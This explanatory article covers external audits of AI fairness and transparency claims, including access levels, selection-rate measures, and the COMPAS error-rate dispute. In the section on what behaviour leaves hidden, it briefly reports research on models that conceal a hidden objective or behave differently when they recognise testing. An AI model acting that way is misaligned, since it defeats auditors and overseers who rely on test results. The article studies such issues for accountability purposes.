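# External Audits of Fairness and Transparency Claims about Deployed AI Systems

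## What an external audit of an AI system is

In an external audit, or third-party audit, of an AI system, someone independent of the organisation that makes or uses the system systematically tests a claim about the system's behaviour. The system may rank job applicants, order the posts on a social network or answer questions about the law. The auditor gathers evidence of how the system behaves and reports how closely that behaviour matches the claim.

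A fairness claim is a statement that a system treats groups or individuals equally in some specified respect. A well-known example involves COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the program was fair and that ProPublica had made statistical errors. Such disputes are difficult partly because there are several measures of fairness, and they can conflict.

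A transparency claim is a statement that what an organisation discloses about a system (its code, data, explanations or user controls) shows how the system works. On 15 July 2026 Elon Musk, the owner of the social network X, promised to publish X's entire code after a security review. According to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), he also said that X would invite outside reviewers to check that the running system matches the published code. Hutchinson pointed out in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (2026) that earlier offers of this sort had fallen short. A month later X released the code that ranks posts in its "For You" feed, including the filter for problematic content (Pensler, *Auf GitHub*). Anyone can confirm that the code was published, but an audit would have to determine whether the same code orders the feed on a user's phone.

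### What separates an audit from other tests

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) define an audit in *AI auditing* as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, with accountability as its purpose. Much of the testing of AI systems fails to meet at least one part of that definition.

Internal testing usually lacks independence. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), a company's own audit team is good at checking source code, training data and model quality before release, and at looking for breaches of regulation. Still, outsiders tend not to find the results credible. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) prefers to call tests run by the product team itself an "evaluation" or "assurance" rather than an audit.

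Firms that a company hires to examine it are harder to classify, and writers use the terms inconsistently. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call a hired auditor "external" and reserve "third-party" for auditors the examined organisation did not hire. Birhane and colleagues call the hired auditor "internal", because a contract ties it to the company. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes that other writers treat "external" and "third party" as synonyms. Readers of an audit report learn more from who chose the auditor, who paid, and who could stop publication than from the label. A hired firm is independent only to the extent that its contract lets it choose its tests and publish its findings.

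Certification is a declaration that a product or organisation meets a published standard. An audit can supply the evidence for a certificate, but an auditor can also test a claim that no standard covers, which is the usual situation in AI. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that examine whole AI systems, found that fewer than 5% of the works it covered cited an established standard or certification. Most also lacked an external, independent auditor, and over 66% were concepts or proposals. In US aviation, by contrast, third-party auditors must complete training in a named quality standard before certifying anyone.

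A certificate is also only as reliable as the test behind it. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), which examines audits of software for interpreting DNA evidence, describes "audit washing," in which a poor audit makes an inadequate system seem credible. Such an audit sometimes meets every formal requirement.

Benchmarking means running models through a fixed, shared set of tasks and comparing their scores, which describe a model in general. An audit instead checks whether a particular system, in a particular use, meets an expectation that someone has spelled out. Birhane and colleagues therefore excluded studies of fairness in the abstract and studies of algorithms that the researchers had trained themselves for the study, and still found 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022. An auditor can use a benchmark's questions if the target and the expectation are specific.

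### The parties

New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated tools for hiring and promotion, involves all the parties to an external audit. The provider builds the tool and supplies it to others. The deployer, in this case the employer, uses it to make or support decisions. A company that screens applicants with its own software is both. The people affected are the candidates, who normally see one decision each and so cannot tell whether a pattern exists. An independent auditor must test the tool before its first use and every year after that, and the public must be able to read a summary. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection acts on the result and, according to Cen and Alur, can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per instance.

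The split between provider and deployer matters because a claim that holds for the provider's product in general may fail for the version an employer has configured. For many fairness claims, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets too strict a standard. This proposal for auditing the safety and security practices of the companies that build the most capable models contends that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. But if a claim concerns who gets an interview, the employer's selection figures measure the combined effect of every component, whoever built it. The underlying model matters when the auditor wants to know why the figures differ or who should fix the difference.

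Local Law 144 names its enforcer, but many audits have no designated enforcer. Diakopoulos stresses that an audit only produces information, which courts, regulators, civil society groups or citizens then have to use. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, gives an example in which the person able to act was a human rights lawyer. He was negotiating a settlement with a large social media platform whose content filters allegedly discriminated against some groups of users. The platform had told him that it could neither reduce the bias nor track progress over time. Metaxa told him that improvement was possible and described the evaluations he should demand as proof.

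### The steps

An audit runs roughly in this order, though auditors often go back a step when access or data disappoint them.

1. State the claim so that evidence could contradict it. "Our tool is fair" is too vague; "our tool selects men and women at equal rates" will do.
2. Choose the population and the measure: whose treatment counts, and which number will express it.
3. Obtain access, which can mean anything from an ordinary user account to a legal right to inspect records.
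4. Collect outputs, either by submitting inputs or by recording what the system gave to real people, and note the date and the version.
5. Infer from the sample to the system. The auditor has to ask whether chance could explain the result, and whether it would hold for inputs outside the test.
6. Report the finding together with the method, the thresholds and the gaps in the data. A company that cannot fault the method has less room to dispute the finding.
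7. Follow up: press whoever can act, and test again after the provider or deployer announces a fix.

Birhane and colleagues put a stage before all of these, "harms discovery", in which the auditor works out what to look for, often from complaints by the people affected. Such an audit may start without any promise from the company. The auditor then states an expectation and tests whether the system meets it.

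Metaxa's group did something of this kind in a study presented in 2026 on what chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude tell people about abortion law. In effect, it expected the answers to be right wherever the user lives. The researchers compiled the law for all 50 US states, broken down by procedure, week of pregnancy and exceptions such as sexual assault. They then collected thousands of chatbot answers to questions people might ask and scored them against the compiled law. Average accuracy was around 78%. It reached 99% in Vermont and fell to 44% in North Dakota, and was generally lower in states with more restrictions, where a wrong answer can harm the user most. By combining the error rates with pregnancy statistics, the group estimated that over 1.3 million people could be getting incorrect information at any given time. That figure depends on how many pregnant people ask a chatbot at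 all, so it is better read as a measure of exposure than as a count of people misled.

### Levels of access

The chatbot study required only the ability to ask the chatbot questions. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual names for the kinds of access an auditor may have.

- Black-box access is the ability to submit inputs and see outputs, and nothing more.
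- White-box access is access to the system's internals, such as its weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) and its code.
- Outside-the-box access is access to surrounding information, such as training data, documentation and deployment records.

The boundaries between types of access are not entirely fixed. Casper and colleagues count source code as outside-the-box information, while Diakopoulos puts it under white-box access. There are also intermediate "grey-box" arrangements, in which the auditor sees some internal values, such as the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words.

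Writers on auditing disagree about how much access the word "audit" implies. Metaxa describes AI audits as a way to study systems without direct access to their internals, and typically without the company's consent. *Frontier AI Auditing* reserves the term for work based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the two definitions are meant for different claims. An auditor can't verify a company's internal security practices by querying its chatbot, but can often find signs of unequal treatment in the outputs of a public-facing system. Deeper access can still help explain those signs.

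### Selection rate, gap and ratio

The simplest fairness audits compare how often a system favours members of each group. Suppose 400 people apply for jobs through a hiring tool, 200 from group A and 200 from group B.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| B | 200 | 80 | 40% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' selection rates, here 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. It is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 for group B and 1 for group A, which has the highest rate.

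The gap and the ratio can give different impressions of the same tool. If the tool selected only 10% of group A and 8% of group B, the ratio would stay at 0.80 while the gap shrank to 0.02. With rates of 90% and 80%, the gap would again be 0.10 but the ratio would rise to about 0.89. A company can therefore quote whichever number makes it look better, which is one reason to choose the measure before collecting any data. Neither number accounts for the applicants' qualifications, and the auditor can't tell from either one whether a difference of 20 people could be due to chance.

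In US employment law, the "four-fifths" convention of the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures generally treats a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, so the tool in the example would narrowly pass. But in June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind them had gone to the White House for review. Auditors can still compute the ratio even if the threshold is withdrawn.

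### Origins in discrimination testing

This kind of audit descends from experiments on landlords and employers, not from accountancy. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces it to economists in the research unit of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, who devised audit studies in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. Metaxa dates its beginnings to the 1960s, when social scientists checked whether employers and lenders were obeying the new civil rights laws.

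In a paired-tester study, two people of different race but otherwise matching circumstances approach the same landlord or employer, and researchers compare how each one fares. Any two testers differ in more than race, so something else could explain a difference in treatment. Researchers addressed this problem with fictitious job applications. They wrote equivalent résumés, used names such as "Emily" and "Lakisha" to signal race, and assigned the résumés to real employers at random. A consistent difference in replies then suggests that the name caused it. The designs were deliberately simple, with coin tosses for the assignment and percentages for the results, because the findings often ended up in court.

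Outsiders also caught bias in at least one computer system early on. American Airlines ran SABRE, which travel agents used to book flights on many airlines. Rival carriers noticed that its search results favoured American and compiled data on the pattern, and the US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983. American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that preferential display was the reason for building the system. In 1984 the board required every such system to disclose, to anyone who asked, the criteria it used to rank flights and the weight of each.

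Sandvig and colleagues proposed in 2014 using the discrimination researchers' method to study online platforms such as Google, YouTube and Facebook. They sketched five designs, from reading disclosed code to paying ordinary users to act as testers, and thought the paid testers the most promising. A housing study estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords, and no single landlord mattered much. An algorithm audit instead names one company, since a single search engine may hold as much as 98% of a national market, and Sandvig and colleagues expected the companies to fight back. According to ESC Center's *Auditing AI Book Released*, two of the four, Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios, co-wrote *Auditing AI*, a 2026 handbook with eleven authors, including Metaxa.

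One of their examples already had the form of a modern audit. Google had publicly said that it would never hard-code rules into its search ranking. In 2010 the researcher Edelman ran health-related searches and found that Google's own health service always ranked first, apparently because of a hard-coded rule. After the finding drew publicity, Google changed its algorithm and stopped putting its own services first.

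## Whether AI systems should be studied by their behaviour

Edelman inferred a hard-coded rule from Google's search results alone. In *Machine behaviour*, published in *Nature*, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) proposed making this kind of observation a science. The 23 researchers, from fields including robotics, economics and evolutionary biology, asked scientists to study AI systems as actors in an environment and not only as pieces of engineering. Their article covers both simple and complex algorithms, and credit scoring is among its first examples.

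### The case for a science of machine behaviour

Algorithms rank news, set prices, approve loans and influence prison sentences, so they affect many people. According to Rahwan and colleagues, people often cannot tell from the code what the effects will be. A short training program can produce a model so complex that its developers struggle to interpret it. Companies usually keep both the model and its training data secret. Even a researcher with full access may fail to predict the outputs, because a system's environment changes, sometimes in response to the system. Effects on a whole society are even harder to predict. A false story read by a few people has little effect, but a system that spreads such stories through a social network may have a large one.

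The people who test AI systems are mostly the people who build them, and they test for performance on a set task. Rahwan and colleagues point out that engineers rarely study experimental method, sampling or causal inference. In a 2019 Quanta Magazine interview, *The Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence*, Rahwan imagined self-driving cars that have eliminated 90% of fatal accidents. Among the remaining deaths, one manufacturer's cars kill far fewer passengers but twice as many pedestrians. Every car might pass its safety benchmark, and nobody would notice the pattern without comparing passenger and pedestrian deaths.

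The article therefore puts randomised experiments, observational inference and population statistics at the centre of the field. Suppose a vendor sells a hiring tool that scores résumés from 0 to 100, and an employer interviews everyone who scores 70 or more. A randomised experiment would repeat the "Emily" and "Lakisha" design on the tool, with men's and women's names. This would isolate the effect of the name, but it wouldn't show how real applicants fared. For observational inference, the researcher would compare real men and women with similar qualifications, though they may differ in some way nobody recorded. Population statistics describe what happened to everyone who applied, for instance that 50% of the men and 40% of the women reached 70, but they don't show why.

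### Tinbergen's questions, asked of a hiring tool

Nikolaas Tinbergen helped found ethology, the study of animal behaviour. He held that a full explanation of any behaviour answers four questions, about its mechanism, development, function and evolution. Rahwan and colleagues ask the same four questions about the behaviour of machines.

Mechanism concerns what currently produces the behaviour. For example, a two-year gap in employment may lower a résumé's score. The mechanism includes the system's surroundings, so a file reader that garbles two-column résumés could lower scores even if the scoring formula were faultless. Development concerns how this particular tool came to behave that way. The vendor may have trained it on ten years of an employer's past decisions, or may keep adjusting it to match the candidates recruiters click on.

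Function concerns what the behaviour does for the people who keep the tool in use. An employer who wants fewer interviews may be content with a tool that rejects everyone with an employment gap, and the rejected applicants are not the vendor's customers. Evolution concerns what the tool inherited. The vendor may have adapted it from a product for another industry, where unbroken employment was a useful signal, and kept the heavy weight on gaps.

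A fairness audit usually aims to show that a gap in selection rates exists, which can be done without answering any of these questions. The answers matter more once someone tries to fix the gap. If employers buy the tool because it rejects people cheaply, the vendor has a commercial reason to let the old behaviour return. An auditor who can only submit résumés will learn something about mechanism but very little about the rest, because the evidence for that is in training records, product histories and sales data.

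Rahwan and colleagues also distinguish three scales of study. At the individual scale, the researcher studies the hiring tool alone. At the collective scale, the researcher also studies other machines, such as the program that decides who sees the job advert, or copies of the same tool at a dozen employers, where one quirk can shut a person out of all of them. At the human-machine scale, the researcher studies how recruiters act on or ignore the scores, and how their choices become training data for the next version. Even if the tool selects men and women at equal rates, as the vendor claims, the hiring process may not, because recruiters may discount women's high scores.

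Researchers can make two kinds of comparison at the individual scale. A within-machine study tests one tool under different conditions, such as different names, jobs or months. A between-machine study sends the same résumés to several vendors' tools. An auditor needs the within-machine comparison to test one vendor's claim. The between-machine comparison helps an employer choosing a tool, since all the tools on sale may have some gap.

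### A market for behavioural tests

A year before the *Nature* article, Rahwan and Cebrian had helped to design an institution for such studies. Epstein, Payne and colleagues (2018) argued in *Closing the AI Knowledge Gap* that researchers build AI systems faster than they study them. They searched the abstracts of 7,241 papers from a leading machine-learning conference, covering 1987 to 2017. They classified a paper as introducing a model if its abstract used phrases such as "we propose" or "novel", and as studying one if it used phrases such as "we examine" and none from the first set. The number of papers introducing models grew much faster. The method is crude, since it would classify a paper that said "we propose a test of existing models" as introducing one, but few people would dispute that trend.

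Their remedy was TuringBox, an online marketplace that would run on reputation instead of money. "Contributors" would upload algorithms, and "examiners" would post tasks to characterise how the algorithms behave. Examiners could be economists or psychologists who could not install a research model themselves. Contributors could easily compare their algorithms with rival systems and would get a public record of their work, at a time when only 6% of 400 authors at two top conferences had shared their code. A company could connect its own product to show that it was free of bias.

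The vendor of a bad hiring tool would have little reason to upload it to the marketplace. Epstein and colleagues partly allowed for this by letting contributors upload scripts that query someone else's system, either through its official interface or by visiting a website as a user would. These scripts would allow external audits in the ordinary sense. Otherwise, the marketplace would tend to collect systems whose owners expected good results, in versions the owners chose.

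### Minds, blame and training data

The word "behaviour" makes it easy to imagine a mind behind the outputs. Rahwan answered in the interview that biologists study the behaviour of ants and single-celled organisms without attributing free will to them. The *Nature* article also warns against treating machines too much like people or animals. Such warnings have limited force because the habit is strong. In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) review decades of research in which people were polite to computers and returned favours to them, even though they knew they were dealing with machines. The paper recommends separating what a machine observably does from the intentions people read into it.

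An auditor can quite easily report that a résumé scored 71 with a man's name and 62 with a woman's without adding that the tool "prefers men", a preference nobody observed. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) makes the same distinction about a chatbot's racist remarks, which break a requirement on its output but do not show that it deliberately chose to break a moral rule. A fairness audit loses nothing by leaving out intentions, because selection rates don't depend on them.

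Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist then at the University of Bath, had a more practical worry, which Rahwan described in the interview. She worried that if people talk about machines as agents, the humans who may be misbehaving will escape responsibility. Rahwan and colleagues reply that an owner is responsible when their dog bites a passer-by, but studying how dogs behave still helps people predict bites.

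The analogy with dogs has two weaknesses, though its conclusion stands. An essay on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's site criticises another author's similar comparison on the grounds that dogs have dispositions that precede any human intervention. A hiring tool has no such dispositions, and its vendor chose the data and the objective, so the vendor is more answerable than a dog owner. The comparison also assumes a single owner, while a hiring tool has a provider and a deployer, and the outputs alone rarely show which of them caused a gap in outcomes. In practice, though, behavioural evidence has tended to increase the pressure on companies. In the SABRE case, the resulting rule bound the firms that ran such systems.

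Another complaint is that studying the machine draws attention away from the data that shaped it. Rahwan and colleagues accept that behaviour can't be separated from the data behind it, and answer that researchers should observe a system across many environments, as political scientists compare voters across countries. For the hiring tool, this answers only part of the complaint. Testing it with varied résumés will show where the gap is large and where it disappears, but not whether the employer's old decisions or the vendor's algorithm caused it. Settling that would normally mean retraining the tool on different data, which an outsider can't do. The complaint therefore has more force against an auditor who recommends a repair than against one who reports a gap.

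### What behaviour leaves hidden

The most serious objection is that different internal processes can produce the same outputs. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore proved a general version of this for machines with a finite number of internal states and fixed rules for moving between them. For any such machine and any finite experiment on it, another machine would have given identical results, although some further experiment could tell the two apart. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (2012) explains the proof in terms of the observer's list of inputs and outputs, which could be the complete rules of a small machine or part of the rules of a larger one.

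A hiring tool could score ten thousand test résumés fairly and still contain a rule that marks down graduates of one women's college, if no test résumé mentioned the college. *Building the Observer into the System* (2014) notes that the next output of a black box can be a complete surprise. It compares claims about a black box to scientific hypotheses as the philosopher Karl Popper described them, which observation can refute but can't finally prove. Moore's theorem therefore gives no more reason to reject behavioural audits than to reject physics.

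Behavioural evidence can also narrow down the possible mechanisms if the researcher picks the right test. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) gives an example from research on learned helplessness, in which animals that have endured unavoidable shocks later fail to escape avoidable ones. Researchers could not distinguish between two explanations of it through decades of behavioural experiments, until they tried an intervention for which the explanations predicted different results.

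Suppose women score lower on a hiring tool either because it responds to their names or because it marks down employment gaps, which are more common on their résumés. An auditor can't tell which explanation is right from selection rates, however many applicants they count. They can find out by changing only the names, or by filling in only the gaps, and checking whether the scores change. This shows which part of the résumé matters, but the auditor generally needs access to the software's internals to learn how it computes the score.

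Whether behavioural evidence is enough depends on the claim. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behavioural tests cannot show that a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. Yet they rate behavioural evidence as sufficient for claims about bias, without any inspection of the model's internals, and call it "often adequate" for demographic bias in particular. They mostly assert this rather than demonstrate it, but there is a clear reason for the distinction. A hidden objective is internal and has to be inferred from outputs, while a selection rate is a fact about the outputs themselves. The exception would be a tool that behaved differently under audit.

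Auditors have a further reason to start from behaviour, which is that they can study it independently. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), which concerns AI models that recognise when someone is testing them, ranks behavioural evidence ahead of evidence from a model's internals partly because outsiders can gather it. A method built around the internals would depend on the cooperation of the laboratory being examined.

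### The renewed case for language-model agents

Since 2025 researchers have revived the behavioural programme to study agents built on large language models. These agents take a series of actions, such as searching the web, running code or sending messages, and adjust to the results. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, compare the model inside an agent to a brain, which makes action possible without determining it. They argue that memory, tools, other agents and human users also shape what an agent does, and they therefore treat fairness as varying with context and not as a fixed property of a model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the code that writes its prompts, calls its tools and manages its state. Two employers could therefore use the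 same model in different harnesses and get hiring agents that treat applicants differently.

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, make the fullest argument for studying AI systems by their behaviour. They begin with two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by persuasion and the other by threats. The two would get the same score if only the discount were measured. The behavioural sciences call this equifinality, reaching the same outcome by different routes. In the paper's notation, M is the measure in use, such as task success, and φ is the property of interest, such as strategy. If two agents have the same M but different φ, then M does not identify φ. A behavioural test is an additional measurement B, taken from what the agents do along the way, that differs whenever φ differs.

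Cherep and colleagues built software that alters web pages before they reach an agent. They changed prices, ratings and other cues in an online shop one at a time, and found that leading agents were far more sensitive to all of them than human shoppers were. An auditor could use the same method to test a hiring agent that looks candidates up online, altering the pages it finds.

Other researchers only observe. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes agents placed on a simulated island without any objective. The researchers recorded 13 of them for 30 hours each from identical starting conditions, and kept the state of the world, the agents' transcripts and the agents' notes to themselves so that they could replay everything. A language model then sorted the recordings into activities. *Read and Ignore* (2026) reports on ten models acting as self-directed agents in public-service settings.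 Fixed rules labelled each of 93,594 turns; 84.1% were exploration of the environment and fewer than 0.1% were communication. Fixed rules will miss things that a language model would catch, but anyone can rerun them and get the same labels. When a language model does the labelling, its errors and biases enter the results, and an auditor has to check those too.

Much of this literature proposes research programmes more than it reports findings. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), for instance, proposes supplementing task scores with profiles of how a system tends to behave, and describes itself as an "initial discipline".

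### Does the case hold for static systems?

Cherep and colleagues restrict their argument to agents. They class image classifiers, spam filters and credit risk models as "static" because these systems turn an input into an output in one step, typically keep no memory, and leave a person to decide what to do. Most fairness audits examine static systems, such as the résumé-scoring tool. Rahwan and colleagues had included such systems from the start.

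Part of the behavioural argument does not apply to simple systems. If the hiring tool had only one rule, to pass anyone with three years' experience, nobody would need an experiment to find out what it would do with a given résumé. Rahwan makes a similar point in the interview about a washing machine, calling its behaviour "uninteresting" because its design predicts nearly all of it.

Reading a system's code can't settle a fairness claim about selection rates, even when the code is simple, because those rates also depend on who applies. Suppose a rule selects every applicant with at least three years' experience. If 60% of the men and 60% of the women who apply in one city have that experience, the impact ratio is 1. If the shares in another city are 60% and 30%, the same rule produces a ratio of 0.5. Most auditors don't have the code anyway. And the person who is supposed to make the decision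 may not be involved, as when an employer automatically rejects everyone who scores below 70.

Equifinality doesn't require an agent either. Imagine two static hiring tools, each with 100 applicants in every row below.

| Applicants | Selected by tool 1 | Selected by tool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Men, warehouse jobs | 40 | 60 |
| Women, warehouse jobs | 40 | 20 |
| Men, office jobs | 40 | 20 |
| Women, office jobs | 40 | 60 |
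| All men | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
| All women | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 |

Both tools have an overall impact ratio of 1, but Tool 2 steers men towards the warehouse and women towards the office, and its ratio within each type of job is 0.33. In the notation of Cherep and colleagues, the overall ratio is an M that does not identify φ, and the breakdown by job is the behavioural test. They concede the general point when they cite work from 2020 on largely static language systems. The researchers in that work found that a system's average accuracy could hide the systematic failure of particular abilities, and they tested for those abilities one by one.

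Static systems are also easier to test than agents. A tool without memory should give the same résumé the same score tomorrow, unless it has a random element or someone has changed it, so the auditor can repeat a test and vary one detail at a time. An agent may respond differently because of something it read an hour earlier. Behavioural evidence is therefore more reliable for the older systems than for agents, although the case for behavioural study in the newer literature concerns agents.

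### What observation can refute or support

Sifakis states that a test can refute a claim about behaviour by finding a counterexample, but that no finite number of passed tests can prove the claim always holds. How this applies depends on how the vendor has worded the claim.

| Claim about the hiring tool | Evidence against it | What a passed test supports |
|---|---|---|
| A woman's name never lowers a score | One pair of résumés, differing only in the name, where it does | No such pair turned up among those tested |
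| Men and women pass at equal rates | A difference too large to put down to chance | Any difference is probably small, for these applicants in this period |
| The tool does not use sex in its calculations | An effect of the name that nothing else explains | The outputs are consistent with the claim |

A single pair of résumés that differ only in the applicant's sex can disprove a vendor's claim that its tool never treats men and women differently. The auditor should still submit the pair several times, because a tool with a random element may give different scores even to identical résumés, so one difference proves nothing. A claim that the tool accepts men and women at similar rates is harder to disprove. Even ten rejected women don't count against it until the auditor knows how many men and women applied and how much the rates could differ by chance.

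The claim about calculations differs because it concerns a process, as did Google's statement about its search ranking. Edelman's findings made a hard-coded rule the most likely explanation, but another process could in principle have produced the same ranking. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that behavioural tests can identify violations within a fixed set of test conditions but do not necessarily establish a single explanation for what they find.

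Passing a test is also weaker evidence about untested cases than people expect. Testers of self-driving cars often assume that a car that can handle a dangerous situation can also handle a milder version of it. Sifakis notes that this is true only if the system behaves consistently, and that AI drivers in simulation have not done so. An auditor of the hiring tool would make a similar mistake by testing applications for senior engineering posts, finding that the applicant's name had no effect, and assuming the same for cashier posts.

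The result is also limited to the time of the test. During *Read and Ignore*, the researchers' supplier stopped serving one of the ten models, so they had to use its successor for some later runs. An auditor who has tested the hiring tool and found no gap can therefore say, for example, that among 4,000 applicants for warehouse jobs with this employer in March, men and women passed at rates within three percentage points of each other.

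## Turning a fairness claim into a measurable statement

An auditor can report a specific result only if the claim is equally specific. In December 2024 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, announced a complaint against IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software for home security systems. IntelliVision had claimed that its software had zero gender or racial bias, and the FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for this. According to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Order Prohibits Facial Recognition Tech’s Unbacked Claims* (2024), the proposed order barred claims about lack of bias unless the company could show "competent and reliable testing".

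IntelliVision's claim can't be tested as worded. It lacks a defined population, and results for well-lit passport photographs may not hold for images taken on a doorstep at night. It also lacks a defined outcome. The software can fail to recognise a resident or mistake a stranger for one, and it may treat groups equally in only one of these respects. The claim would also have to define the groups, including the number of racial categories, and include a measure for comparing them and a tolerance. Without a tolerance, almost any claim of equality is false, because two measured rates are rarely exactly equal. An auditor could test this version: "Among adult residents of homes with our cameras, the rates at which the software fails to recognise men and women differ by at most one percentage point."

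### The COMPAS dispute

The choice of measure can determine whether an audit finds a system fair, as it did in the dispute over the COMPAS reoffending scores. An auditor can calculate the gap or ratio in selection rates between groups from the system's decisions, without outcome data. When a system makes predictions, the auditor can also wait and compare them with what happened.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how its reporters turned a fairness claim into a measurable statement. Through a public records request, they obtained the COMPAS scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the pretrial cases and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They counted someone as a reoffender if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated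 5 and above as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, labelled low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, labelled higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, labelled low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, labelled higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 805 / 1,795 = 45% | 349 / 1,488 = 23% |
| False negative rate | 532 / 1,901 = 28% | 461 / 966 = 48% |
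| Positive predictive value | 1,369 / 2,174 = 63% | 505 / 854 = 59% |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labels higher risk. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom it labels low risk. Write Y = 1 for a person who reoffends and Y = 0 for one who doesn't, H = 1 for a higher-risk label and H = 0 for a low one, and G for the group. The vertical bar means "among people with". Error-rate balance then requires both of these equalities:

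P(H = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) = P(H = 1 | Y = 0, G = b)

P(H = 0 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(H = 0 | Y = 1, G = b)

COMPAS clearly fails this test, and ProPublica's accusation rested on the failure. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains that the company behind COMPAS, Northpointe, defended it with a different measure, the positive predictive value (PPV). This is the share of people labelled higher risk who do reoffend. The values of 63% and 59% are close, and ProPublica agreed that about 60% of such labels were right for both races. Other critics of ProPublica relied on calibration, which applies the same idea to every score s:

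P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b)

Chouldechova confirmed in ProPublica's data that COMPAS is approximately calibrated, and that its error rates are unbalanced across the range of cut-offs.

Northpointe also objected to counting medium scores as higher risk. ProPublica answered that the disparity grew when only high scores were counted, with black non-reoffenders three times as likely as white ones to be labeled high risk. In another answer, ProPublica wrongly concluded from a statistic called the likelihood ratio that a white defendant labeled higher risk is more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with the same label. Its own table shows that 59% of white defendants and 63% of black defendants with that label reoffended. The ratio measures how far a label should shift an estimate of the chance of reoffending, and the two groups had different estimates before the label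 was considered.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important mistake in the two-year samples. An excess of reoffenders in such a sample would inflate the predictive values but not the false positive rate, which is calculated only from people who did not reoffend.

### Why the measures conflict

Both sides had calculated their main figures correctly, and a small example shows why they could disagree. Imagine two groups of 100 defendants. In group A 50 people will reoffend, and in group B 30 will, so the base rates are 50% and 30%. In group A the tool flags 40 of the 50 reoffenders and 10 of the 50 others. Its FNR and FPR for that group are both 20%, and its PPV is 40/50, or 80%.

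Suppose the tool also flags 80% of the reoffenders in group B, or 24 of the 30. For the PPV to be the same in both groups, 80% of the people flagged must reoffend, so only 6 flags can be wrong. Group B has 70 non-reoffenders, so its FPR is 6/70, or about 9%. Raising the FPR to 20% would take 14 wrong flags, and the PPV would drop to 24/38, or 63%.

The general rule follows from the same counting. In a group of N people with base rate p, the tool flags (1 − FNR) × p × N people correctly and FPR × (1 − p) × N people wrongly. The ratio of wrong to correct flags must also equal (1 − PPV) / PPV. Putting these together gives Chouldechova's equation:

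FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the PPV is 100%, meaning the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

In ProPublica's data, the base rates of reoffending were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. A tool with equal PPV and equal FNR for both groups would therefore have had an FPR about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white ones. Any tool that met Northpointe's standard would have had some imbalance in error rates, but not necessarily this one.

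Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for scores. They require a stricter kind of calibration, in which 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend in each group. They also require the average score among reoffenders, x, to be the same in both groups, and likewise the average among non-reoffenders, y. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, p, so p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, which rearranges to y = (1 − x) × p / (1 − p). Two groups with different base rates can share the same x and y only if x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, a tool could satisfy all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as their score, but the score would not distinguish between people. The proof also applies to a judge's private estimates.

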